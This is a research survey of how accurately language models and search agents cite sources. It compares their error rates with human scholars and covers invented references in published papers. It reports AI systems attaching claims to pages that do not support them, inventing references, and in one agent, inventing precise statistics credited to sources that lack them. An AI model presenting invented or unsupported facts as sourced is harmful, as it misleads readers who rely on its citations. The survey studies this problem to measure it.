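Tracing a statistic usually means starting from a claim and finding its source. CiteME, a benchmark that Press and colleagues published in 2024, tests this with 130 excerpts from computer science papers. Each excerpt makes a claim with its one citation removed, and the task is to find the cited paper. People found the right paper for 69.2% of the excerpts, while CiteAgent, an early system that let GPT-4o search a database of papers, did so for 35.4%.

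Commercial products also gave wrong answers even with search. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Columbia University's Tow Center had given eight AI search tools passages from news articles and asked them to identify the original article. Over 60% of the answers were wrong. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, some tools invented links, and some cited syndicated or copied versions instead of the original.

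*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) improved on CiteAgent mainly by changing what the model could search. CiteAgent matched queries against titles and abstracts, then tried to open the full paper, which often failed. CiteGuard can search for a phrase inside the text of many papers at once and retrieve the sentences around the excerpt. The researchers designed it to check citations but tested it on the same 130 excerpts. They also asked specialists whether the papers it suggested were acceptable alternatives to the original.

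| System | Found the original paper | First suggestion acceptable to specialists |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69.2% | not measured |
| CiteGuard with DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| CiteGuard with Kimi-K2 | 59.7% | 71.6% |
| CiteGuard with Qwen3 | 53.1% | 66.0% |
| CiteGuard with GPT-4o | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| CiteAgent with GPT-4o | 35.4% | 50.5% |
| CiteGuard with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.2% | 48.4% |

The best version's score was within about one excerpt of the human score. With only 130 excerpts, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, so the test can't show whether that version or the humans did better. The choice of model made a larger difference than the new search tools, which added ten points to GPT-4o's score.

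This near-equality applies to computer science. Choi and colleagues also tried CiteGuard with Kimi-K2 on 20 biomedical excerpts and 20 from physics and mathematics. It found 28.3% of the papers in the biomedical set and 55% in the other. These samples are very small and have no human score, but they give no reason to assume the system would match a medical researcher.

CiteME also treats the paper that the human author cited as the right answer. That paper may only repeat the claim, so a system could score perfectly and still send readers to a secondary source. For the eight-second attention span, it might return the Microsoft report that many people cite. CiteGuard sometimes stops without suggesting a paper when its searches find nothing relevant, but CiteME does not test whether it would correctly do so for a phantom statistic, because every excerpt in the benchmark has a real paper to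 find.

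## Whether cited pages support what models write, and how scholars compare

When language models search the web, they usually cite real pages on the right subject, but many of those pages do not contain the claims they are cited for. Most published failure rates for models are higher than the 16.9% that Baethge and Jergas estimated for medical articles. But the tests of models measure different things from the medical audits, and most rely on automated judges that make mistakes, so it is still unclear whether models misreport their sources more often than scholars do.

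### A test of 14 models

A *deep research agent* is a program in which a language model searches the web repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a long report with links. In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the professional services firm PwC tested 14 models in this role. They used 130 questions from two existing collections, and each question required the agent to combine several sources.

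A simple program, without a language model, split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to any earlier sentences in the passage that had no link. For example, if an agent wrote three sentences about attention spans and put one link after the third, all three would be checked against that page. Models often cite this way, but the rule may also pair a sentence with a page that the model never meant to cite for it.

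The researchers then downloaded each cited page and made three checks. They first checked whether the link opened. Next, a language model acting as judge read up to 5,000 characters of the page and decided whether it was on the same topic as the sentence. In the third check, called the fact check, the judge compared the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. A sentence failed this check if the page contradicted it or lacked the information, or if the judge was uncertain. The fact check therefore tests whether the cited page supports the sentence, and a sentence that fails may still be true.

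For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of citations passed the fact check. The rate was 59% for GPT-5.2 and 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the three openly available models, 24% to 51% of citations passed, and these models produced a usable report with citations for no more than 40% of questions. A reader who only checked that the links worked and the pages looked relevant would notice few of these problems.

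Some newer models did worse than earlier versions. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 54%, compared with 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 passed 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2.

The results probably rest on fewer than 130 questions per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a report with citations for 83.3% of its questions, which matches 25 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. All 14 success rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, so each model may have answered only 30 questions. The reports contain many citations (GPT-5 Mini's had 1,272 cited sentences in total), so the gap between 39% and 77% is unlikely to be chance, but differences of a few points between models mean little.

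### The effect of more searching

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many tool calls two of the models could make. A tool call is a single use of an outside program, such as a web search. The table gives the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
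| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop was about 42 percentage points, though the paper describes it as about 42%. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell by 62 points, or 79% of its starting value, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 22 points, or 28%. Links kept working and pages stayed on topic at every search depth.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has gathered many sources is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but their scoring could account for part of the decline, because they judged each link separately even when a sentence had several. If a sentence compares a British survey with a Dutch one and links to both, each page supports only half of it, so both links could fail even though the two pages together support the whole sentence. An agent that searches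 more will probably write more sentences of this kind.

The samples may also have been small. The paper does not give the number of citations at each depth, but Claude's percentages at 10, 50 and 70 calls could have come from as few as 39, 49 and 47 citations. With samples that small, each of these pass rates would have a margin of error of about 14 points. GPT-5.4's fall from 46% to 17% between 10 and 150 calls would be too large to be chance even with the smallest samples that fit its percentages, 98 and 120 citations.

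The main test does not quite match this pattern. The paper states that the leading companies' models made 73 to 211 tool calls in that test. If those are calls per report, the depth test would predict a pass rate of about 17% to 37% for GPT-5.4, but it passed 48%. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, and the evidence for both comes from only two models.

How much of each page a model reads may also matter. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a small Qwen model write cited summaries on 63 research topics and varied how much of each source it saw. When the model saw 400 characters of each paper its search had found, the papers supported 45% of its cited claims. With 1,500 characters, they supported 58%. Chaganti also gave the model the papers that human authors had cited on the same topics. Support then rose from 37% at 400 characters to 58% at 1,500,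 so at the longer length the model reported these papers no more accurately than the ones its search had found.

Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, an agent that opens 100 pages may have to work from a short extract or summary of each. This would lower citation support even if the model never confused two sources. Onweller and colleagues did not measure how much of each page their agents read, so they could not separate this explanation from overload.

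### Where the errors enter

Many deep research systems divide the work between several agents. Searchers collect and condense pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an *orchestrator* directs the others and assembles the final report. In August, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three openly available systems of this kind, using 20 questions for each.

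They started with sentences in the final report that needed a citation but had none that supported them. For each one, a language model acting as judge searched everything the orchestrator had received for supporting passages. If it found none, or if the orchestrator had mishandled the citations, the orchestrator was at fault. Otherwise the judge repeated the test on the agent that had supplied the passage, working backward until it found a fault or reached an original page.

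In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the errors were hallucinations, meaning that nothing the agent had received fully supported the sentence. The rest were citation mistakes, where the agent had support for its sentence but relied on notes that had no citation or left out citations it should have carried over.

AI-Q's orchestrator was more reliable than its researchers, making mistakes in 31% of a sample of its sentences, compared with 71% for the researchers. Many of the researchers' errors presumably never reached the final report. The method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator, because it works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher invented a number and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the method would count only the orchestrator's mistake.

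Agents rarely made mistakes when they condensed one document at a time. AI-Q's extracts from single pages had problems in 4% of cases, compared with 62% of sentences in its summaries of several pages at once. This gives some support to the view that models lose track of sources when they combine them.

TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model throughout, supported only 7% of the sentences that needed a citation, compared with 59% for AI-Q, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues found that its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attached them to sources that did not contain them. Each could become a new phantom statistic, and its working link makes it look researched.

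The judge in this study was GPT-5 mini. It agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q, so the study's exact percentages are uncertain.

### Citations in ordinary conversations

Deep research reports are a small part of what people ask chatbots for. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek conversations donated by 613 people. They also sent 1,000 prompts directly to models from the same companies.

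The researchers split the answers that used web search into single claims. They looked for support for each claim on the page linked immediately after it, then on other pages the answer cited, and finally on pages the search returned but the answer did not cite. The page linked immediately after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the platform and setting. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only on pages the answer did not cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support on any page the researchers could check.

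The total behind the 30% to 46% figure includes claims with no link, so the figure is not a pass rate for citations. The results are more useful for separating kinds of error. If a claim appears in an uncited search result, the model probably took it from that page and failed to cite it. If no page contains the claim, the model may have produced it from memory. In ChatGPT's answers, claims with no support scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the attached link supported. Missing support is therefore some evidence that a claim is wrong, though many unsupported claims must still have been true.

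Amani and colleagues used a small model from each company to judge that company's answers, to avoid sending private conversations elsewhere. The judges may have differed in strictness, so comparisons between the companies are unreliable.

### Medical answers and news

The best-known test in medicine is an automated method called SourceCheckup. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to test seven models on 800 medical questions, checking about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Even with web search, the sources GPT-4o cited did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

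The two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If every answer had just three statements and errors fell at random, about two-thirds of answers would contain at least one error. Some questions are evidently harder to answer from sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), the researchers' account of an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-4 with retrieval did worst on questions based on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The model's sources fully supported only 30% of those answers.

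In one of that article's examples, the model stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups of people, and cited a source that had concluded the opposite. In another, it recommended a starting dose for one type of defibrillator, citing a source that discussed only a different type. The gambling claim distorts its source and would count as a major error in a medical audit. An auditor who didn't read the source closely might miss the defibrillator error, because the source was about the right kind of treatment.

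According to Stanford HAI, SourceCheckup counted a statement as supported if any source in the same answer supported it, even if the model had cited a different one. About 30% of statements were unsupported in both the 2024 version, which tested GPT-4 with retrieval, and the 2025 version, which tested GPT-4o with web search.

The largest study of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers, including claims that the cited source did not support, answers with no sources and sourcing claims that nobody could verify.

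Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The average without Gemini was about 18%. The answers date from May and June 2025. Between a similar BBC test some months earlier and this one, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. A brief search in late 2026 found no later repeat, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July.

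### Comparing the failure rates

These rates are hard to compare with one another, let alone with the rate for scholars. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how four mid-sized open models cited passages from scientific papers when answering research questions. Of these studies, it examined the writing most like the kind that medical auditors check.

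| Study | Unit counted | Share that failed | Is a missing citation a failure? | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | Each place where a medical article cites a source | 16.9% | No | People |
| Onweller and colleagues | Each pair of a sentence and a link | 23% to 61% for leading companies' models | No | Language model |
| Wu and colleagues | Each statement in a medical answer | About 30% for GPT-4o with web search | Yes, unless another source in the answer supports it | Language model |
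| EBU | Each whole answer about the news | 31% | Yes, if the answer has no sources | Journalists |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Each sentence that needs a citation | 41% to 93% | Yes | Language model |
| Goo and colleagues | Each pair of a sentence and a passage | About 3% to 18% | No | Five automated judges |

Counting errors per answer rather than per claim can reverse a comparison between chatbots and scholars. The EBU figure of 31% counts an answer as a failure if it has a significant sourcing problem anywhere. If each answer contained ten claims and errors fell at random, a failure rate of less than 4% per claim would be enough to produce that figure. By the same standard, nearly every medical article with 100 references would fail, so the 31% is not evidence that chatbots misreport sources more often than scholars.

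Tests that count missing citations are also stricter than the medical audits, which check only claims that have a reference. Such an audit would leave out many of the citation mistakes that Hirsch and colleagues found in AI-Q. But many medical auditors count secondary quotations as errors, while a model's citation passes if the page contains the claim. If auditors ignored secondary quotations, scholars' error rate would be somewhat lower.

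The studies also treat severity differently. About half of the errors in medical articles are minor. The fact check in Onweller and colleagues covers numbers and dates and can only pass or fail a citation, so even a small slip fails. The total error rate of 16.9% for medical articles is therefore a better comparison than the 8.0% for major errors. But the judge in Onweller and colleagues also failed citations in uncertain cases, so some of these failures may not be errors.

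The amount of source text the judge reads can also change the result. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting off a source after a fixed length makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher, because the supporting sentence may come after the cutoff. Web pages also change, and some block automated visitors. A human auditor who has the full published article is less affected by these problems.

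The biggest difference may be in how the texts are written. Medical articles go through co-authors, reviewers and editors over months, and they mostly cite other papers. A deep research agent writes its report in one attempt from web pages on any subject. A closer human comparison would be a consultant or student writing a sourced report in an afternoon, but the medical audits don't include such reports. When Goo and colleagues gave models passages from scientific papers, the failure rate was close to the rate for scholars or well below it. This task was easier than finding sources on the open web, but the result suggests that much of the gap in the other tests comes from the conditions and not from a fixed inability to report a source.

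### Errors by automated judges

Goo and colleagues got their range of 3% to 18% by having five automated judges assess the same answers. With the most lenient judge, the rate of unsupported citations was about 3% for models working without a research system, and with the strictest it was roughly 14% to 18%.

The judges mostly agreed about which citations were good but not about which were bad. Among three judges that the researchers compared in detail, 60% to 80% of the citations that one judge rejected were accepted by another. Human auditors seem to have similar difficulty agreeing on minor errors.

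A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of unsupported citations that it correctly rejects, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of supported citations that it wrongly rejects. Together they determine what a test reports:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

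Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they did not publish its sensitivity or false-alarm rate. Suppose, for illustration, that these were 90% and 15%. GPT-5.2's citations failed the fact check 41.2% of the time, so its true rate would be (0.412 − 0.15) / 0.75, or about 35%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate would fall from 23.2% to about 11%, below the 16.9% for scholars.

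How Claude Opus 4.5 compares with the scholars depends heavily on the judge's false-alarm rate, the share of good citations it wrongly rejects. If the judge still catches 90% of bad citations, Claude's true error rate matches the scholars' at a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Claude does worse than the scholars if the false-alarm rate is lower and better if it is higher. For GPT-5.2 to match the scholars, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 31%.

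Goo and colleagues measured the error rates of their five judges on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled. The most lenient judge rejected 54% of the unsupported claims and 10% of the supported ones. If the PwC team's judge had the same error rates, the true rates would be about 71% for GPT-5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5. As a judge, GPT-4o rejected 92% of the unsupported claims but also 54% of the supported ones.

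Those error rates do not carry over from one kind of text to another. A judge that wrongly rejects 54% of good citations would give a failure rate of at least 54%, but in the same study no judge gave a rate above about 18% on the models' own answers. The labelled claims were evidently harder to judge than most sentences in the answers. Correcting a published rate therefore requires people to label a sample from the same reports.

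A single figure for agreement with people doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. The judges used by Amani and colleagues agreed with human annotators on 93% of examples, but the other 7% could be a mix of false alarms and missed failures, or nearly all one kind. If most are false alarms, the true failure rate is lower than the reported one.

Human auditors also make mistakes, so correcting only the models' figures is unfair to the scholars. If the auditors had the same illustrative sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the scholars' 16.9% would fall to about 2.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 would again look worse than the scholars. The auditors' real error rates are probably different, since they read the sources themselves and often discussed disagreements, but few audits measured those rates.

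It would therefore help if the same judge assessed both human and model text. As long as the judge rejects bad citations more often than good ones, and does so at the same rates for both, its errors change the size of the gap but not which side does better. A brief search in late 2026 found no such study, though one may exist.

Such a study could build on Chaganti, whose 63 topics each came from a published paper. For a fair comparison, the same judge could check the citations in those papers and in the model's summaries against the full text of the sources. People would also need to label a sample from both, without knowing who wrote each sentence, because automated judges may be more lenient towards text that resembles their own. The result would apply only to computer science papers.

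### Support and provenance

Even a perfect judge would miss most phantom statistics, as would the medical audits, because a citation passes if the cited page contains the claim. A report that credits the eight-second attention span to Microsoft and links to Time's article would pass all three of Onweller and colleagues' checks, since the article contains both the number and the misattribution.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes three properties that readers tend to confuse: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Systems have improved most at citing sources that exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations that a medical search tool gave for 150 prompts and confirmed none as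 fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the answers. The tests of citation support measure the second property. Whether a number can be traced to its origin is part of whether a source is good enough, because a page that repeats an untraceable number is not an adequate source for it.

In the EBU study, journalists could not trace the origin of a claim in one of Gemini's answers. The answer was about a gesture by Elon Musk, and it cited a Wikipedia page as the source of a claim about the gesture's appeal to extremists. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in Le Monde. If a judge had checked only whether the Wikipedia page contained the claim, the answer would have passed on that point.

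The way models choose their sources may make this more common. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots tend to cite websites that are more popular than the average site in their search results. Popular sites are often more careful, but Time, which misattributed the attention-span figure, is far better known than the specialist blogs that traced it. In that case, a preference for popular sites would lead a model to the misattribution rather than the correction.

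Improving citation support could fail to reduce phantom statistics, or even make them more convincing. A model that used to state the eight-second figure without a source might now cite a page that contains it, and a reader who checks the page will find the number there. To detect the problem, a judge would have to trace the number back through each source the page relies on.

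## How often models invent references, and how many reach print

Language models without a search tool often invent references. In two of the largest tests, about half of the references they gave did not exist. Published papers contain far fewer invented references, usually less than 1% of the total in 2025, but the number has risen steeply since 2024.

### Asking models for lists of references

For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and extracted 331,809 from the answers. A program searched for each title in an index of computer science papers, in Google Scholar and on the open web. It marked a reference as invalid if the closest title was less than about 90% similar, a threshold that lets a long title differ by a word or two. By this standard, 50.3% were invalid. The researchers checked 400 of the references marked invalid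 by hand and agreed with the program on 392.

Xu and colleagues instructed the models to give exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and never return an empty list. A model that could supply only 12 suitable papers when asked for 20 had to invent the other eight or break the instructions. The researchers therefore call their rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate of rates in ordinary use. The table shows the share of invalid references with the models' search and step-by-step reasoning settings off and on.

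| Model | Search and reasoning off | Search and reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 75.8% | 68.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.3% | 79.7% |
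| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95.3% | 94.6% |

For nine of the 13 models the rate changed by less than one percentage point, but this is poor evidence that search doesn't help. Xu and colleagues reached all the models through an outside service, and they warn that its settings may not have turned on the companies' own search tools. Results from finished products were very different. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce an entirely invented reference and failed every time, although its references had extra words, wrong authors and dead identifiers. The check of 4,979 references from the medical search tool OpenEvidence also found no confirmed fabrications.

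Models in the *GHOSTCITE* test invented references most often where they had probably seen the least training data. The share of invalid references rose from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025, which few of the models could have been trained on. The share also varied by field, from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries.

Invented references also varied from one attempt to the next, as the theory of rare facts predicts. When the researchers repeated a request to GPT-5, about 51% of its valid references were titles it had already given, compared with 4% of its invalid ones.

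### Real papers with wrong details

A reference can name a real paper and still get its authors, year or identifier wrong. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues distinguished these errors from invented references in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026). They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without access to web search.

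Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in four large indexes. Another 30.9% named a real paper with an identifier that led to it, and 12.0% named a real paper without one. The models declined to answer in the remaining 1.7% of cases.

The references with working identifiers usually had the right journal (97.1%) and year (95.8%), but only 51.7% had a correct list of authors. Typically, the model gave the right first author and invented the others. Of all answers, 14.9% had no mistakes of any kind.

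A test that checked only whether the cited paper existed would have scored Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the same, because both named a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of their answers. But Opus 4.6 named those papers' authors correctly 78.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 28.7%, so 54.6% of Opus 4.6's answers were fully correct, compared with 19.9% of Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5.5 came close to Opus 4.6, with 48.1%.

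Newer models did better as a group, but the five released in 2026 still invented 35.3% of their references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of any model, 10.2%, mainly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references, compared with 13.0% for Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. At the other extreme, the very small Ministral 3B invented 98.4%.

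Fifty of the 69 passages were published with an invented reference. This made the task harder than usual, since there may be no real paper that fits such a sentence. It also let Topaz and colleagues test whether models repeat fabrications that are already in print. The models hardly ever did, so the references they invented were mostly new. On a scale from 0 to 1, the titles they gave had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the ones in print.

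### How the request affects the rate

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models in March 2026 and found that the share that were invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%).

These rates count some badly described real works as invented. Naser's program gave each reference up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and the main results count anything below 80 as invented. A reference with the correct title but the wrong authors and year would score only 60. The program labelled scores from 65 to 79 as "probable" matches, and a second check by a model with web search classified 71 of 75 such references as real. The true rates of invention are probably lower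 than the published ones.

Naser also asked models questions on the same topics without requesting references. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference, and Naser concludes that models invent references because users ask for them. This is reasonable for entries in a reference list. However, the program that checked the answers counted a reference only if it had at least two features such as an author and year, a journal name or an identifier. It would not have counted a sentence like "a Microsoft study found that attention spans have fallen to eight seconds", so the experiment cannot show that models rarely misattribute claims unprompted.

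All ten models also invented references more often when asked for "recent and influential" ones than for "seminal and foundational" ones. The published rates were 74.1% and 55.0%, respectively. Both are well above the overall rate of 41.7%, which is hard to explain, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

All three tests included DeepSeek-V3.1. Its rate of invented references was 14% in *GHOSTCITE* and 29% in Naser's audit, while in the biomedical test fewer than half of its answers named a real paper with a working identifier. In the first two tests the model could choose which papers to name, so it could name famous ones. The biomedical test asked for one particular missing reference, which is closer to what a writer does when looking for a source for a claim they have already made.

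### An estimate from 111 million references

Invented references in print are hard to count because a real work can also fail to match a database record, for instance when the journal is obscure or the page was badly scanned. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much the share of unmatched titles rose after people began to use language models, without deciding which individual references were invented.

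The researchers collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles, and three preprint repositories, where authors post papers before a journal has reviewed them. The repositories were arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The researchers matched 95.1% of the titles by searching two large indexes. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works and to repair garbled titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched for these in Google Scholar.

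The share of references still unmatched was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers treated that level as the ordinary rate of error and counted only the excess as invented by language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT.

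The researchers estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. The estimate assumes that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year, and it depends heavily on PubMed Central, which accounts for 8,140 of the 12,738 invented references estimated for August. The researchers checked only a 10% sample of that library's papers and evidently scaled up the result.

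This study has a baseline without models, which any estimate of amplification needs. The increase could still have other causes, such as *paper mills* (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts). But within arXiv, fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, which supports the researchers' view that language models are a major cause.

The method could overcount invented references if models reword the titles of real papers so heavily that they no longer match. It could also undercount them, because the researchers accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. An invented reference would pass this check if enough authors copied it.

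Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so a handful of wholly fabricated papers cannot explain the increase. Papers with invented references tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, senior authors on these papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers, and small teams had higher rates of invented references than large ones.

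Peer review removed few of these references. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. This figure covers only papers that journals accepted, so it doesn't reflect cases where an editor kept false references out of print by rejecting the paper.

### Whom invented references credit

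In arXiv papers, the names in invented references were 22% less likely than those in real references to belong to an identifiable researcher. When a name did match someone working on the right subject, that person was usually prominent. These researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in real references from the same month and field. Quotations also tend to be misattributed to famous people, but in these references the work itself does not exist.

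Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in papers containing invented ones also favoured productive and highly cited authors. Models may therefore be affecting which genuine papers receive credit, on a much larger scale than the invented references alone would suggest.

Google Scholar has entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that the number of these entries with no real publication behind them has risen steeply since 2024. An author who looks up an invented reference may find such an entry and take it as confirmation that the work exists. In the survey that Xu and colleagues ran alongside their test, 72.6% of respondents took their reference details mainly from Google Scholar's "Cite" button.

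Not every such entry comes from a language model. Xu and colleagues describe a supposed 2018 paper on detecting tampered computer chips that exists only as a Google Scholar citation record. They suspect its authors may have been citing an internal or restricted document.

### The Lancet audit and a sample of journals

Topaz also led a team whose audit of biomedical papers, published in the Lancet, found a much lower rate. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the team examined 2.5 million papers added to PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about 0.004%.

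*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) explains that the team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number. A program looked up each identifier and compared the record it found with the title in the reference. If they didn't match, the program searched four databases for the title, and the team counted the reference as fabricated only if none of them had it. The program was right about 91% of the references it flagged. But the count missed any invented reference without an identifier, and about 29 million references in the collection went unchecked.

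The average is low, but the share of papers containing a fabricated reference has risen steeply, from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The increase between 2023 and 2025 was about sixfold. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, distinguishes this from the twelvefold increase quoted in headlines, which is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

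Some papers contained many fabricated references. In a 2025 article on a type of urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the article's narrow subject and named real urologists.

For *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, published in Nature, Naddaf and Quill (2026) worked with the company Grounded AI to screen about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 were unclear. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 applied to all 7 million scholarly publications from that year, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference. This estimate is rough, and the true number could be higher because the journalists did not check several hundred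 other publications that the software flagged as possibly containing invented references.

In one case from their article, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a paper in a dental journal had cited a work under his name that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he wrote in 2021, but the reference listed the journal as Nature and gave a false identifier. A co-author of the dental paper explained that the reference had come from ChatGPT, and the journal later corrected it.

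### Conference papers

Several teams have audited papers from computer science conferences, where many authors use language models heavily. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). More than half of those 275 came from EMNLP, the last of the three conferences that year.

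Bienz and colleagues compared references in papers from four high-performance computing conferences before and after the arrival of chatbots. They found no non-existent or reworded titles in 2021, but 38 in 2025, spread across 13 of the 353 papers (3.7%). The 2025 papers also had 46 references whose listed authors were mostly wrong, including references to non-existent works, while the 2021 papers had none. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers disclosed using it for references. In one paper, the web address in a genuine reference ended with a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links, although the authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar.

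The *GHOSTCITE* audit found a smaller increase across eight conferences on machine learning and computer security. An average of 0.89% of papers had an invalid reference from 2020 to 2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025. At the earlier rate, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have been affected, but about 235 were. The difference of about 105 papers is a rough measure of the increase that coincided with wider use of AI.

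The earlier rate shows that people also cite works that nobody can trace. One security paper from 2022 cited a 2021 conference article that does not appear in the conference's proceedings. Some errors spread by copying. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper, "AugMix", probably because the "cite" button on a conference website supplied it.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report a much higher rate for two of the same conferences. In their audit, about one in twenty papers from NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. That would be about 22 USENIX Security papers in 2025 alone, whereas Xu and colleagues found 11 with at least one invalid reference in six years. Much of the difference is probably because Russinovich and colleagues also counted real works with substantially wrong author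 lists, which a title check would miss.

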